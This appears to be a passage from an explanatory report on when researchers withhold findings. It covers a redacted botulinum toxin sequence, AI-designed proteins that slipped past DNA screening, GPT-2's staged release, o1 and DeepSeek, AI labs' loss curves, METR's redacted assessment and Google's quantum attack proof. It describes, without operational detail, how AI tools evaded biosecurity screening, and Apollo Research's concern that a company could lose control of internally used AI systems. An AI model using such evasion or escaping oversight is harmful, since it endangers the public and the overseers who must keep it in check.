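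That paper described the supposedly new botulinum toxin, which researchers at the California Department of Public Health had found in a baby with botulism. They feared that someone could use its genetic sequence to make a weapon whose effects could not be treated, so they consulted several federal agencies and decided to withhold the sequence. The journal waived its rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database, and planned to publish this sequence once an antitoxin existed. Fouchier told the journalist Helen Branswell that the researchers could have waited for the antitoxin before publishing anything, and asked, "Why rush now?" The journal's deputy editor said it was important to tell other scientists about the toxin.

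The warning turned out to be wrong. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years to receive the bacteria, KRCU (2014) reported. CDC and University of Wisconsin researchers then found that an existing antitoxin for type A, one of the seven known types, completely blocked the new toxin. The product in the government's emergency stockpile worked too. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP that the California team had used an older military antitoxin, which might have been less potent, though she called this a guess. The toxin's sequence showed that it was a hybrid of two known types, one of them type A. Food and Drug Administration scientists published the sequence in December 2014, after learning from the CDC that a treatment already existed.

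In one sense, redaction worked as intended, because the journal published the warning and the sequence stayed secret until officials thought it was safe to release. But the false alarm lasted longer than necessary, probably mainly because the bacteria were slow to arrive and researchers could not test antitoxins without them. The missing sequence may also have contributed, because it would have shown other laboratories how closely the toxin resembled type A and given them good reason to try a type A antitoxin.

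Paul Keim, a former chair of the biosecurity board, praised the California researchers for recognising the danger and the journal for publishing the warning. But he thought qualified laboratories should have received the bacteria sooner, perhaps before publication, and that the researchers could have sent them the sequence under a confidentiality agreement. Instead, other scientists had to determine the sequence again. Keim warned against using security as an excuse to hinder competitors. He proposed giving such data to a neutral third party, or setting a date after which the researchers would have to release it. The California department replied that it did not usually handle discoveries of this kind, and had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat.

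### Managed access to AI-designed proteins

In 2025 a study in Science used a neutral third party much as Keim had suggested. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, so that they don't supply someone with the DNA for a toxin. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite a toxic protein so that the software no longer recognised it. The study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, reports that thousands of these variants passed undetected. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

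The team began with coordinated disclosure, privately telling the government and a few DNA companies, which helped to write and test improved software. In July 2024 it told the industry's international consortium, whose members could then install the fixes. It released a preprint that December and published in Science in October 2025. Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that the main screening systems had their first fix within two weeks, but that the team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish.

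The experts the team consulted gave contradictory advice. Some thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others wanted to withhold them altogether. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies, described the process at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). He said reviewers' opinions depended largely on their tolerance for risk. The most cautious tended to have too much influence, because the team kept removing material until everyone was satisfied. *Science*'s peer reviewers then asked the team to restore some of it.

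The solution was to publish the findings and put the sensitive data under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, decides who may see the data. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that applicants must give their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the data. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. There are three tiers of restricted material:

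- the rewritten protein sequences;
- the same sequences with a record of whether the screening software caught them;
- the computer code.

IBBIS intends to approve most legitimate researchers. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, said rejected applicants would be told why and could challenge the reasons. She and her colleagues had decided what to restrict by asking how much each item would add to what a malicious person could already do with public tools. This allowed them to publish considerably more in Science than in the preprint.

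The restrictions have no fixed end date. The agreement allows IBBIS to release material once the risks have subsided, so somebody will have to judge when that has happened. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is supposed to take over. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system indefinitely, which few other research groups could do. At the workshop, Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, said that academics and small companies can't afford such systems and that governments would need to help. Valda Vinson, an editor at Science, said that access rules should be fair to scientists with fewer resources.

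Before it published, the Microsoft team had decided who would control access, on what terms and with whose money, whereas the flu researchers had no such system when the board asked them to redact. The team's task was also easier because DNA companies already had the improved software and could use it without the restricted data, while flu laboratories needed the withheld mutations themselves. The software protects the public only where companies use it, and most screening is still voluntary, with standards that vary between suppliers, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026). The software may also become outdated. When the study appeared, Diggans noted that the AI tools it had tested were already two years old, and he wanted researchers to repeat the exercise every six months.

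## Language models: from GPT-2's staged release to unpublished training methods

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers can keep either the trained model or the training method to themselves while making the other available. In 2019 OpenAI described in some detail how it had trained GPT-2 but at first withheld the full model. By 2023 anyone could pay to use GPT-4, but OpenAI no longer disclosed how it had made the model.

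### GPT-2 and the replications of 2019

OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could often continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk.

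OpenAI withheld GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the training code and the dataset. It released a much smaller model and a technical paper describing GPT-2's design and how the team had collected the training text. A competent group therefore had most of the method and lacked mainly the trained model. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

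In May OpenAI turned this into a "staged release" of increasingly large models. It had released a model with 124 million parameters in February, and followed it with one of 355 million in May and one of 774 million, half the full size, on 20 August. Between stages it looked for signs of misuse and gave the larger models to research partners.

Others soon built models of the same size. In May researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they said had cost about $25,000 to train. They held back the large version and studied how to detect its output. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, also chose not to release a large GPT-2 model. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish his model. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI.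 His model was also weaker than the original. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

For about six months, several groups that could have released a full-sized model chose not to. That ended on 22 August, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. Wired reported that they had used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. They argued that anyone with that much money could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to learn to detect machine-written text.

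OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November. Other developers had already released larger models, but OpenAI still completed its staged release so that the field would have a full test case. It also reported that, in a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-sized model and 6.07 for the one before it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which OpenAI thought was too low for a detector to be used alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

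The staged release may have had little to do with that last finding. Anyone could download Gokaslan and Cohen's model during the final ten weeks, and there was still no strong evidence of misuse. The more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was not very useful to people who wanted to deceive others, although ten weeks is a short time and such people have reason to hide what they do.

### Whether the warning was publicity

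According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought OpenAI had taken a sensible precaution, while others dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. OpenAI maintained that the decision was an experiment in handling high-stakes research. In its February announcement, it had said that it was not sure the decision was right but that AI researchers would eventually need to settle when to publish.

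More detailed arguments appeared on both sides. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) was posted the day after the announcement on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning. It presented the case for release because the author thought that side had received too little attention. The author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, and agreed that judging malicious uses required people from several fields. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it. Critics had pointed out that society had coped with Photoshop, and the essay replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

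OpenAI gained publicity, but its later conduct fits its stated aim fairly well. It shared the withheld models with outside researchers, published a tool for detecting their output, explained what it was watching for and eventually released everything. A company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to do most of this. The critics had a stronger case about the danger, which OpenAI had suspected but never demonstrated. The staged release worked as a norm for a few months among groups that knew and talked to one another, much as Breit's committee had in 1940, but two graduates who disagreed with it were able to end it.

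### How developers stopped publishing their methods

In 2020 OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, including its size and the sources of its training data, but let people use the model only through OpenAI's servers. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it withheld the method too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave the model's scores on dozens of tests, including a simulated bar exam on which it ranked with the top tenth of candidates, but no details of its size, design, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

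Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years, because very powerful AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Both reasons supported the same decision, and outsiders normally have to guess which mattered more, so Sutskever's ranking is unusually direct evidence of motive.

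Selling access to GPT-4 while withholding its method was consistent with the safety argument. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who misuse it, but someone who learns the method can build a model without those controls. The arrangement also brings in revenue and keeps competitors from copying the product, however, so it would have suited a company with no interest in safety.

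Google had been more open. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that it considered strategic faced a six-month delay, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. The newspaper presented the restrictions mainly as an effort to protect Google's competitive position.

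These delays resembled ordinary trade secrecy more than anything Szilard or the biosecurity board had proposed. The company alone decided which papers were dangerous, and six months was long enough to help it commercially, since new models appeared every few weeks. By 2025 leading developers usually announced new models with pages of test scores and a description of the risks, but said very little about how they had trained them.

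### What o1 revealed to DeepSeek

OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, illustrates how much a result can reveal without the method. Before answering a question, o1 wrote out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad on a single try, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o.

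Besides reporting o1's score, OpenAI said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. It also published graphs showing that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning about each question. Rivals therefore knew that the gain was large, roughly where to look for it, and that investing more in the method was likely to improve results. In the bakery example, this would be like announcing the thirty-day loaf, attributing it to fermentation, and adding that a longer fermentation made the loaf last longer.

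OpenAI did not say which problems it had trained o1 on, how it had graded the model's attempts, or which algorithm had adjusted the parameters. Apart from a few full examples, it also showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. Its stated reasons included competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation. A rival could have used the full reasoning to train its own model without discovering how OpenAI had produced it.

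On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that scored 79.8 per cent on the same exam, against 79.2 for the finished version of o1. Anyone could download R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the accompanying paper, explained how the company had trained it. DeepSeek had to find at least four things that OpenAI had not disclosed:

- a base model good enough to produce some correct solutions by chance;
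- a source of reward that the model could not easily cheat;
- an algorithm cheap enough to run on a large model;
- a way to make the resulting reasoning readable.

For the reward, DeepSeek used simple rules. A program checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, or whether computer code passed its tests. The algorithm sampled a group of answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the group's average:

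advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of one for each correct answer and zero for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the four correct answers more likely and the reasoning in the other 12 less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so the base model has to be good enough to succeed occasionally.

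This procedure alone raised the exam score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began again with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds of training to make R1. The paper also reported that DeepSeek had tried grading every step of the reasoning and searching systematically through a tree of possible steps, and that both approaches had failed. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 used one or both. OpenAI's announcement had pointed rivals to reinforcement learning but had not ruled out either approach.

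DeepSeek may already have been close to the method when OpenAI announced o1, so the dates do not show that it needed only four months to find it or that the announcement saved it years. DeepSeek had published its algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, so it was already working in the right area. It released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, only 69 days after OpenAI's announcement, which would have been very fast for a group starting from nothing. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar method on the same day that R1 appeared, so several groups may have been close. News of o1 may have mainly persuaded them to put more people and computers on the problem.

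A third possibility is that DeepSeek copied OpenAI. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models. When Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper that September, DeepSeek denied having trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that the web pages used for its base model contained some text those models had written. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had written after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, so his statement is good evidence that DeepSeek independently rediscovered at least the central ideas.

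DeepSeek, by contrast, published its method along with its result. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reported reproducing the basic effect in a small model on a number game, for less than $30 of computing. Small groups had not managed this in the four months when they had only OpenAI's result. OpenAI's announcement seems to have helped mainly large laboratories that could nearly do the work already, while DeepSeek's method helped almost everyone else.

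### How far open models trail closed ones

One measure of the lead time developers get from secrecy is how long their models stay ahead. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of what models can do into a single index. It found that GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. OpenAI kept its method secret for both models, so secrecy did not guarantee a long lead. But a model loses its lead when any better model appears, including one from the same company, so the figures reflect the pace of competition more than how long the methods stayed secret.

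The gap between open-weight and closed models is a better guide to how quickly a capability reaches the public without controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, even if its developer has not published the training method. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones, had trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. These estimates compare different groups of models over different periods, so they do not show that the gap had widened.

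Both probably understate how far behind open developers are. Developers choose when to release a model, and some tune it for well-known tests, which can make it look closer to the frontier than it is in ordinary use. The comparison also leaves out models that closed laboratories have finished but not released. In November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of its models' progress that included an unreleased model well ahead of GPT-6.2, the best it was then selling.

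Faster progress also gives a laboratory that stays six months ahead a larger lead in capability. Epoch AI found that since the first version of o1 appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. Open-weight models may reach today's frontier within months, but closed developers will have more capable models by then.

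### OpenAI's 2026 record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of result on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a record of how well the company's pretrained models predicted a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use methods such as reinforcement learning to make the model reason and follow instructions.

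The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the sample, the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the results. A lower loss means better prediction. According to Pachocki, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities (strictly, geometric averages) of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token, so a small change in prediction accompanied a large change in what the models could do.

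Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. He thought the urgent need to agree on safety measures outweighed this, and proposed that companies use loss to set common limits. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power each model had used, what data it had trained on, or which changes to the method had lowered the loss.

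Two days later Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models, which fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, OpenAI would make the previous four years' progress in about seven months.

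Outsiders could learn from this that OpenAI's pretraining had begun improving quickly again, and roughly when. They could also see where earlier progress had come from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them must therefore have come after pretraining.

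The record does not show why the loss fell. A sudden gain could come from a new discovery, AI systems helping with the research, or more computers. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information already explains most of the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, and then used computing power it had not been able to exploit. gw considers this the explanation that any alternative must improve on, and criticises METR for leaving it out. Raschka wanted the same chart plotted against computing power, which would have helped to settle the question.

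Some of the acceleration may also come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so later models would look worse than they are and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits its sample of code was small. A developer could also lower its loss on code by training on more code, without improving as much at anything else.

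The figure of seven is approximate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's estimate as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. It also reports that two indices of what finished models can do, Epoch AI's and METR's own, show no matching acceleration. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which raises test scores without changing the loss much.

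o1's advance would not have shown up in the loss record at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, the successor to o1. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found something similar in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. He was not sure that this would hold for closed models.

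Competitors probably learned less about what was feasible from the record than they had from o1. They already expected more computing to lower the loss, whereas few had been sure that reasoning training would work so well. But they did learn that OpenAI had reached a loss of 0.76, and Pachocki added that he expected further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. A rival whose own loss had stopped falling now had reason to blame its methods rather than pretraining itself.

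Publishing the result also prompted a competitor, Anthropic, to release its own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. According to Techkoll, METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear because the loss had flattened less beforehand. The two companies used different samples of text, so nobody can compare the curves directly. Neither company had to reveal a training method to publish its curve.

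### Whether secrecy slows the danger or hides it

The main argument for secrecy is that anyone with enough computers can use a published training method, including people who would build a model without safeguards. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but it cannot take back a published method. Small groups could reproduce R1's effect once they had the recipe. Some developers of small models also have techniques that match other developers' scores with a fraction of the computing, so publishing those techniques would help people who cannot afford a large data centre.

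Secrecy is less effective against a large competitor. The best models depend more on large amounts of computing than on any single method, and a company that can afford the computing can usually also afford researchers to look for the method. It may also hire them from the laboratory that found it. Criminals do not need the method either if they can wait for an open-weight model. One company's secrecy delays them only until someone else finds the method and releases a model, as DeepSeek did. A delay of a few months may still be valuable if defenders use it, for example, to repair software before attackers have a model that can find its weaknesses.

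Critics reply that keeping methods secret makes it easier to hide risks from the public. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that AI companies know far more about their systems than governments and independent researchers do. Companies share especially little before they release a model, citing both commercial and safety reasons. The report warned that this makes it harder for others to help manage new risks.

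In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, extended the argument to models that companies use internally and may never release. A company could use such a model to do AI research and help build a better one, then repeat the process. Outsiders would see few signs of this, because most rules and safety tests apply when a company releases a product. Stix and colleagues feared that a company might lose control of its systems, or gain enough power to threaten democratic government, before outsiders knew that its capabilities had changed. They proposed that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, limit which people and systems can use the strongest models, and share information about them with selected parties, including governments.

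Their objection applies more to hiding results than to hiding methods. The public does not need to know a company's training method to know that it has a much stronger model or that AI is doing much of its research. But a company that wants to protect a method may also hide the result, since o1 showed how much rivals can learn from a result. Outsiders also need some details to judge whether safety claims are sound.

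METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult it is to separate the two. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but kept the right to redact anything not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

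This was a form of managed access. Readers know that METR, an independent group, saw the evidence, and they know what it concluded. But they cannot check its reasoning, which matters because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also said that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine that evidence. Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, but a company that was only protecting its lead would give the same one.

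Companies may withhold safety methods too. A detailed description of a filter can help people get around it, and some safety methods also make a better product. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which described a technique that safety researchers had helped develop. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. The technique soon became standard across the industry. A company that discovered something similar today would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret, even though competitors could use it to make their models safer.

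The Financial Times also reported two claims about Google DeepMind that concern safety more directly. One employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. The employee also said DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. If the employee was right, the secrecy harmed users of Gemini and ChatGPT most.

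## Google's proof of a quantum attack it did not publish, 2026

In March 2026 researchers at Google announced that they had found a way for a future quantum computer to break a common form of cryptography with fewer computing resources than earlier methods required. They kept the method secret but released a zero-knowledge proof that they had it, so their readers needed to take much less on trust than readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic, who relied on METR's reading of evidence they could not see. About two months later a researcher in France published a similar method, and a member of Google's team concluded that researchers should publish such results openly.

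### What elliptic-curve cryptography protects

Elliptic-curve cryptography lets computers confirm who sent a message and agree on secret keys over an open network. The Google paper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of this cryptography, including web traffic, encrypted messaging, software updates, electronic passports and cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin.

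Each user has a private key, which is a secret number k, and a public key that anyone may see. An elliptic curve is a set of points that satisfy an equation. Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, uses y² = x³ + 7, calculated with remainders after division by a very large prime. A rule for adding points turns any two of them into a third, and the public key is the sum of k copies of a fixed starting point. Someone who knows k can compute this quickly by repeated doubling, so that adding a thousand copies takes 14 steps rather than 999. Nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to work back from the public key to a k of 256 binary digits. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* says that doing so might take billions of years. Anyone who managed it could sign messages as the key's owner, and so could spend the owner's bitcoin or pass off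 malicious software as a genuine update.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could do it. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Shor's algorithm adds curve points for a vast number of possible values at once, and the results interfere in a way that reveals k.

No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough to run the attack. Google's best chip, Willow, has 105 qubits. But the people who must replace elliptic-curve cryptography need to know how large the machine has to be, because the replacement will take years. If a company needs ten years to switch and a large enough machine is eight years away, the company should have started two years ago. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published replacement algorithms, known as post-quantum cryptography, in 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's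 *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026), the US government plans to finish switching by 2035, and Google aims to do so by 2029.

Defenders may not get much warning from smaller attacks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in the comments on his blog post *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 is like asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. He expects progress to be very fast once error correction works, so defenders have to rely on estimates.

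### What Google announced

The number of logical qubits the attack needs sets the size of the machine, and the number of Toffoli gates largely determines the running time. Individual qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine hundreds of physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. A Toffoli gate is an operation that flips one qubit only if two others are both 1.

Babbush and colleagues had designed two circuits, or lists of operations, for the attack. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The best earlier design by gate count, from 2023, needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Another design needed only 1,100 qubits, but more than 100 billion gates. Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough. The 2023 design required almost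 20 times as many.

At 15 microseconds a gate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. Half the calculation is the same for every key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and then break a particular key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, and the sender's public key is visible during that time. An attacker might therefore be able to steal the coins before the payment is recorded.

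On the same day, researchers at the California Institute of Technology and its spin-off Oratomic published a design for a different kind of machine. It needed fewer physical qubits for each logical one, and they estimated that a machine using 26,000 atoms as qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about ten days. Together, the two announcements made the threat look considerably closer.

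Google's team withheld its new circuits, although it had published its earlier ones in full, including those for breaking RSA, the other widely used system. Babbush and colleagues argued that the estimates had to be public, because people who thought the attack was harder than it is might put off switching, but that the circuits might help an attacker. They cited the practice of coordinated disclosure, in which embargoes usually last a few months but often run longer for hardware flaws or problems that need new technical standards. They thought elliptic-curve cryptography clearly qualified as hard to fix. In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that the company had consulted the US government, and they urged other teams to follow Google's example.

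The case for withholding was stronger than in the bird flu dispute in one respect, because a bank can install post-quantum cryptography without seeing Google's circuits, whereas flu laboratories needed the withheld mutations. But coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication, and Babbush and colleagues gave no date for this when they made their argument. If Google waited until every target was safe, it would never publish, because some targets can never be repaired. An early type of Bitcoin address that exposes the public key holds more than 1.7 million bitcoin, and owners who have lost their private keys cannot move their coins to safety.

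The researchers also needed people to believe their estimate. They thought an alarming estimate without evidence could itself amount to an attack, because a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence. They used a zero-knowledge proof to provide evidence without revealing the circuits.

### How the proof works

Suppose Anna says she can tell two brands of cola apart by taste, and Ben doubts it. Ben tosses a coin where she can't see it to decide which brand to pour, then asks her which it is. If she is guessing, her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers Ben can be confident that she can do it. He has learned nothing about how she does it, because he already knew each answer before she gave it. Ben has to choose what to pour, because if Anna chose, she could pass without tasting anything.

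In Google's case the secret is a circuit, and each test asks it to add two points. The statement that Google proved about its smaller circuit is that it possesses a circuit which

- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits;
- performs at most 17 million operations, of which at most 2.7 million on average are Toffoli gates or a close equivalent;
- correctly adds points on Bitcoin's curve for all 9,024 test inputs, which the checking program derives from the circuit itself.

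The statement about the other circuit allows 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

Google proved this for a single addition because the whole attack consists mostly of 28 additions in a row. Each addition also needs about 197,000 gates to look up the point to be added. The total for the smaller circuit is therefore 28 × (2.7 million + 0.197 million), or about 81 million gates, which is within the 90 million Google announced. An ordinary computer can test an addition circuit on one input at a time, but it can't carry out the attack, which requires running the circuit on a vast combination of inputs at once.

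Google first published a hash of each circuit so that it could not swap in a different one later. The Partnership on AI has suggested using hashes in the same way for a modern version of the sealed deposit.

Google had to convince strangers with a published proof, so it had nobody like Ben to choose the tests. Its program instead feeds the entire circuit into another hash function and uses the resulting long stream of random-looking digits to pick the 9,024 inputs. Changing even one gate changes all the inputs, so Google could not choose easy inputs and then design a circuit to suit them.

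A cheat could still try many slightly different versions of a faulty circuit, hoping that one would pass by luck. If a circuit gives wrong answers for 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing is 0.99 multiplied by itself 9,024 times, which is less than one in 10³⁹, and no one could try enough versions to beat those odds. But a circuit that is wrong once in a thousand times has about one chance in 8,000, so a patient cheat could succeed by trying thousands of versions. In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) describe an open contest that used the same kind of test. About half of the entries they audited included a search for lucky inputs. The proof therefore shows that Google's circuits are right at least 99 per cent of the time, but not that they are always right. That accuracy is enough for an attacker, because even if errors of 1 per cent built up over 28 additions, the attack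 would succeed about three times in four, and the attacker could run it again.

The last step was to show that Google had run the tests. Google used SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that simulates a computer and proves that it ran a given program correctly. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the total. If the total is 5, the proof shows that somebody ran the program on two numbers that add up to 5, but not whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's program took the secret circuit as its private input. It calculated the hash, generated the tests, simulated the circuit on each one and counted the qubits and gates. It would have stopped with an error if the circuit had failed a test or exceeded a limit. SP1 recorded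 the state of the simulated computer at every step and converted this record into mathematical relationships that hold only if each step follows correctly from the one before. It then compressed the result into a short proof, which anyone can check without seeing the circuit or repeating the run.

*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography firm Symbolic Software, describes the proof's limits. The proof covers only one addition in Shor's algorithm, although the remaining steps are well known. It doesn't support the figure of 500,000 physical qubits, which assumes that engineers can keep error rates as low in a huge machine as they have in small ones. Outsiders also can't check the design for mistakes or look for ways to improve it.

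Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that their statement revealed two features of the design, a conventional type of addition circuit and a standard way of grouping the additions. They thought neither would surprise an expert. They also noted the irony that the final proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge such a proof.

### The forged proof

Trail of Bits forged a proof about two weeks later without a quantum computer. The forged proof, which passed Google's original verification, was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Such a circuit would have beaten both of Google's on every measure, but it did not exist.

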